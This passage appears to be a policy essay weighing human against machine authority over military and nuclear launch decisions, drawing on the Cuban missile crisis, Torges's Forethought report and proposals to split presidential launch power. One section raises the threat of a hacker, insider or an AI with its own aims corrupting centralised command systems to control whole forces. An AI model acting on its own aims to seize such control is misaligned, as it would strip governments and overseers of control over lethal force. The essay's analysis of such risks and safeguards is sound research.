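But people often discover what they value only when they face the actual case. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisers agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the United States would attack the site responsible. Four days later, a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy held off, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. A machine following the advisers' plan could have identified the site correctly and still been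 wrong to attack it.

Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would be vulnerable to this problem. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued more generally in 2015 that nobody can write moral judgement down completely as rules. A modern language model isn't limited to rules, so it might have noticed the reasons for restraint. Its advice would then have been useful to Kennedy, but he, not the model, would have had the authority to abandon his own government's plan.

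### People can refuse an order

An army depends on obedience, but soldiers can still question an order, delay it or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) calls this independence a safety valve. If machines that always obey replace soldiers, they will carry out corrupt orders that soldiers might have resisted.

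The case for human judgement holds even if machines make no mistakes. A perfectly accurate missile would hit its target just as reliably if the president had ordered the strike in a rage. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order. He had no clear legal power to do so, but human officers could still have chosen to follow his instruction.

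Nuclear forces select and train crews to act promptly on orders, because an enemy who expects them to refuse may not be deterred. In 1973 the US Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile training after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. His case suggests that human refusal is a weaker safeguard in nuclear forces than elsewhere.

Torges suggests that AI systems further down the chain of command could also reject orders on narrow grounds such as legality. Such a system might refuse more consistently than a frightened lieutenant would. But the government that owned it could remove the restriction, perhaps overnight, while finding and replacing thousands of officers who might refuse would take much longer.

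### Slowness leaves room to settle

Kennedy's advisers leaned towards air strikes on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, but towards a naval blockade by the end of the week. The delay also gave Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to exchange letters. Faster systems might have prevented both the change of mind and the exchange of letters. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the bombing of a city could not be undone.

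Speed can be useful in gathering facts, though. O'Brien gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet ship that American intelligence photographed at a nuclear storage base and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963, so during the crisis military planners prepared to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that nuclear warheads were already there. Software that connected the photographs immediately would have given Kennedy another reason for caution.

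Using more machines could also leave officers less time to think about each warning. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Stanislav Petrov had only one alarm to consider in 1983, whereas an officer with a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

None of this shows that a human has to make the decision. A machine can wait for as long as it is programmed to, and may be less likely than a general to act early. Software could follow the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions. The argument from delay supports using slower procedures and having forces that can survive an attack, which would help whether a person or a machine made the final choice.

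### The other side must be able to bargain

Kennedy and Khrushchev could each guess what the other feared, because both were politicians with hardliners at home and families who would die in a nuclear war. A leader facing an enemy's automatic system would have nobody to persuade. If both countries had such systems and neither could back down, the first mistake would lead to war.

A machine with published rules might still be easier to predict than an erratic leader. Belyakov's document suggested notifying the adversary when the automatic system was switched on, presumably because a deterrent only works if the adversary knows about it. Language models can also negotiate, which the older systems could not.

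Rivals would find it hard to trust each other's command software because they can't inspect it. Human procedures have a similar problem. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its cautious launch procedures to Washington, which probably wouldn't have believed it. But each side at least knew that humans were in charge of the other's weapons. If private software were in charge, a rival couldn't be sure what kind of decision-maker it was dealing with.

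### One flaw, the whole force

Torges worries most about automation putting a large part of an armed force under a few systems. A hacker, an insider planning a coup or an AI with its own aims would then need to corrupt only those systems to control all the forces under them.

An example with invented numbers shows why average accuracy can hide this. Suppose 100 military units each have a 1 per cent chance of acting on a false order, and that human crews make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least one unit acts is

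1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

but the chance that ten or more act is less than one in ten million. Now replace the crews with identical software that is ten times as reliable. The chance of any wrongful action falls to 0.1 per cent, but when the software fails, all 100 units act together.

For an army, relying on humans could well be safer, because a country can survive one rogue battalion but might not survive the loss of its whole force. With nuclear missiles, a single unit could kill a million people, so software might be safer. The calculation also makes humans look safer than they are, because crews who receive the same forged order, or see the same false attack on their screens, won't make independent mistakes.

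Torges suggests borrowing three kinds of protection from nuclear command. *Integrity* measures, such as codes, make sure that an order is genuine. *Containment* measures limit how much of the force any one system can reach and keep the systems from all sharing a weakness. *Soundness* measures check whether a genuine order is acceptable, for example by requiring a second person's agreement. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their control, but they tend to resist the third because it limits what they can do.

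### What would be left if the machine were perfect?

If a machine never misread a sensor or misjudged whether an attack was under way, several current objections to AI would disappear, including hallucination and poor handling of corrupted data. Automation bias would matter much less, since people could safely accept the machine's assessments. The arguments in the table would be affected differently.

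| Argument for a human decision | With a machine that is always right about the facts | Favours several people over one? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the act | Survives, but that person could decide in advance | Not clearly, since shared blame is easier to avoid |
| The choice is about values | Survives | Yes, if legitimacy needs more than one person's view |
| People can refuse | Survives, because the order itself may be wrong | Yes |
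| Slowness leaves room to settle | Supports delay, which a machine could also provide | Somewhat, because consultation takes time |
| The other side must be able to bargain | Partly survives, because rivals can't verify the machine | No |
| One flaw could turn the whole force | Survives, because accuracy doesn't prevent theft or misuse | Yes, if each has separate information |

A perfect warning machine could still have a formal role. A government could require both a president's order and the machine's confirmation before launching in response to a reported attack. This would stop a president from launching because of a false alarm. But the requirement would also give an enemy a reason to blind the machine, so it would have to lapse once nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack.

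### Why only one human?

A machine that confirmed attacks would be no help against a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first, because there would be no attack to confirm. Only other people could object, and an American president doesn't need their agreement to launch.

The Soviet Union apparently did more to divide the power to order a launch. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the General Secretary couldn't give the order alone, although there is little evidence about who else had to agree. That arrangement would have offered some protection when Brezhnev was ill.

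In 2018 the American scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, before a first strike, the defence secretary should certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, first introduced in 2016, would instead require Congress to declare war before any first use. Congress would be a more independent check, because a president can dismiss cabinet members. But it would be much slower, and its debate could warn the enemy.

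Defenders of the president's sole authority argue that a divided command might fail to respond in time, and that enemies might doubt its resolve. This objection is serious for retaliation under attack, since an enemy might kill someone whose consent was required. It is much weaker for a first strike, where the president chooses the timing and could usually wait an hour for a second opinion.

Adding people won't fix every kind of error, as the two-person crews in Skitka's flight simulator showed. But an attorney general can tell, without better radar data, that a president is drunk or that a proposed strike has no lawful purpose.
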